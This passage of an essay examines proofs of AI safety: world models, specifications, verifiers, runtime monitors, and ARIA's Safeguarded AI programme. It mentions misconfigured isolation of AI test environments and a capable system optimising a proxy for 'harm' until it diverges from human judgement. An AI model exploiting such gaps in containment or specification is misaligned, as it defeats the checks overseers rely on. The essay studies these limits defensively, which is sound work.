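Some premises cannot fail by a small amount. In 2026, some AI evaluations ran in test environments whose isolation from outside systems was misconfigured. Any argument that these tests were safe because nothing inside could reach the outside relied on a false premise, and a bound that covers small violations would not have helped.

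The sceptic's third step is then hard to answer, unless the designer has proved what happens without that premise. A second barrier helps if its proof does not rely on the first barrier. For example, a test environment might contain no working passwords for outside systems, so a faulty network setting alone would not give access to those systems.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

The argument matters most for proposals to prove that powerful AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such proposals with three components:

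- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, and the world model relates molecular structures to disease. The guarantee is conditional on that model, so if the model represents a dangerous sequence as harmless, the system can approve it even though the proof is correct.

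Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Learned simulators that nobody can interpret are near the bottom. Models that human experts have checked rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. A specification that must hold in every possible world is at the top. This last kind of guarantee assumes nothing about the environment, so the sceptic's argument does not affect it, but few useful requirements can be met in every possible world. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for many purposes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

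One of several defences against errors in the model is conservative over-approximation, where the model allows more behaviour than designers expect. A self-driving car's model might let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The proof then covers every pedestrian within that limit, but not one who runs at 5 metres per second. Raising the limit would include the runner but force the car to drive more slowly near everyone.

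Another defence is to use a probability distribution over several models. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Probability that it is correct | Risk of harm if it is | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| B | 29% | 1% | 0.29% |
| C | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The total risk is 1.36%, and most of it comes from the least likely model. A verifier that used only model A would report a risk of 0.1%. The calculation is useful only if someone thought of model C and gave it a reasonable probability.

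If a model may be wrong with probability up to ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Dalrymple and colleagues use this accumulation bound.

They also suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before each renewal. This helps only if the checks between periods find errors in the model or reduce ε. Otherwise, with ε = 0.0001, ten periods of 1,000 steps at 90.5% each multiply to 37%, the same as a single run of 10,000 steps.

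The last defence is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup system with weaker assumptions if observations contradict the model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller instead would be dangerous in a moving car. As on the train with weak brakes, the monitor must detect the error in time, but with a toxic molecule, the first observation that contradicts the model might be the harm itself.

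### Is the world too complex to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that nobody could build an accurate enough world model, even in principle. They answer that a model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. The guarantee degrades gracefully in this way only if the designers recognize the uncertainty. Verdi's developers, for example, did not include a limit on stack memory because they had not considered it.

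They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. A critic can reply that a system can sometimes act reliably without an accurate model by correcting errors as they occur, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room warm without predicting the weather. A dangerous system might do the same. Even if it had an accurate model, people might not understand that model well enough to use it in a proof. Proving safety is also harder than causing harm, because a proof has to rule out every way the system could cause harm, while the system needs only one.

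Dalrymple and colleagues' most general answer is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing alone, because tests also assume that future conditions resemble the test conditions, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create new conditions by itself. But tests and proofs miss different problems, which is a reason to use both, as they recommend. For example, a test on the real computer includes the effects of rounding and limited memory even if nobody thought of them, whereas a proof includes them only if they are in the model.

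The specification can also be wrong. They warn that a convenient substitute for a concept such as "harm" may match human judgement in ordinary situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes for the substitute. Even with a perfect world model, the proof would then rule out the wrong outcomes.

### What the British programme has built

The British research agency ARIA set out to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA compared the intended guarantees to those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, moves £18 million from training AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She explains that AI has progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

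According to the web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, the agency also cancelled a planned funding call for AI in physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main field of application. Earlier projects continue, including one that has built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients, based on interviews with more than 80 people in the industry.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for secure software. The change also makes the sceptic's argument easier to answer. A program's environment consists largely of other programs and hardware, which engineers can inspect and sometimes replace, unlike the weather or the economy. Still, the 16 bugs in verified systems show that even a software environment can violate assumptions nobody noticed.

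Ammann expects that as AI systems write more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and monitors that compare observations with the model while a system runs. She also points out that anyone who receives a proof needs a reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. That reason would be missing for the networks that changed their behaviour with the number of images processed at once. ARIA's 2026 funding call supports teams that build and verify security-critical components and teams that carry out adversarial evaluation.
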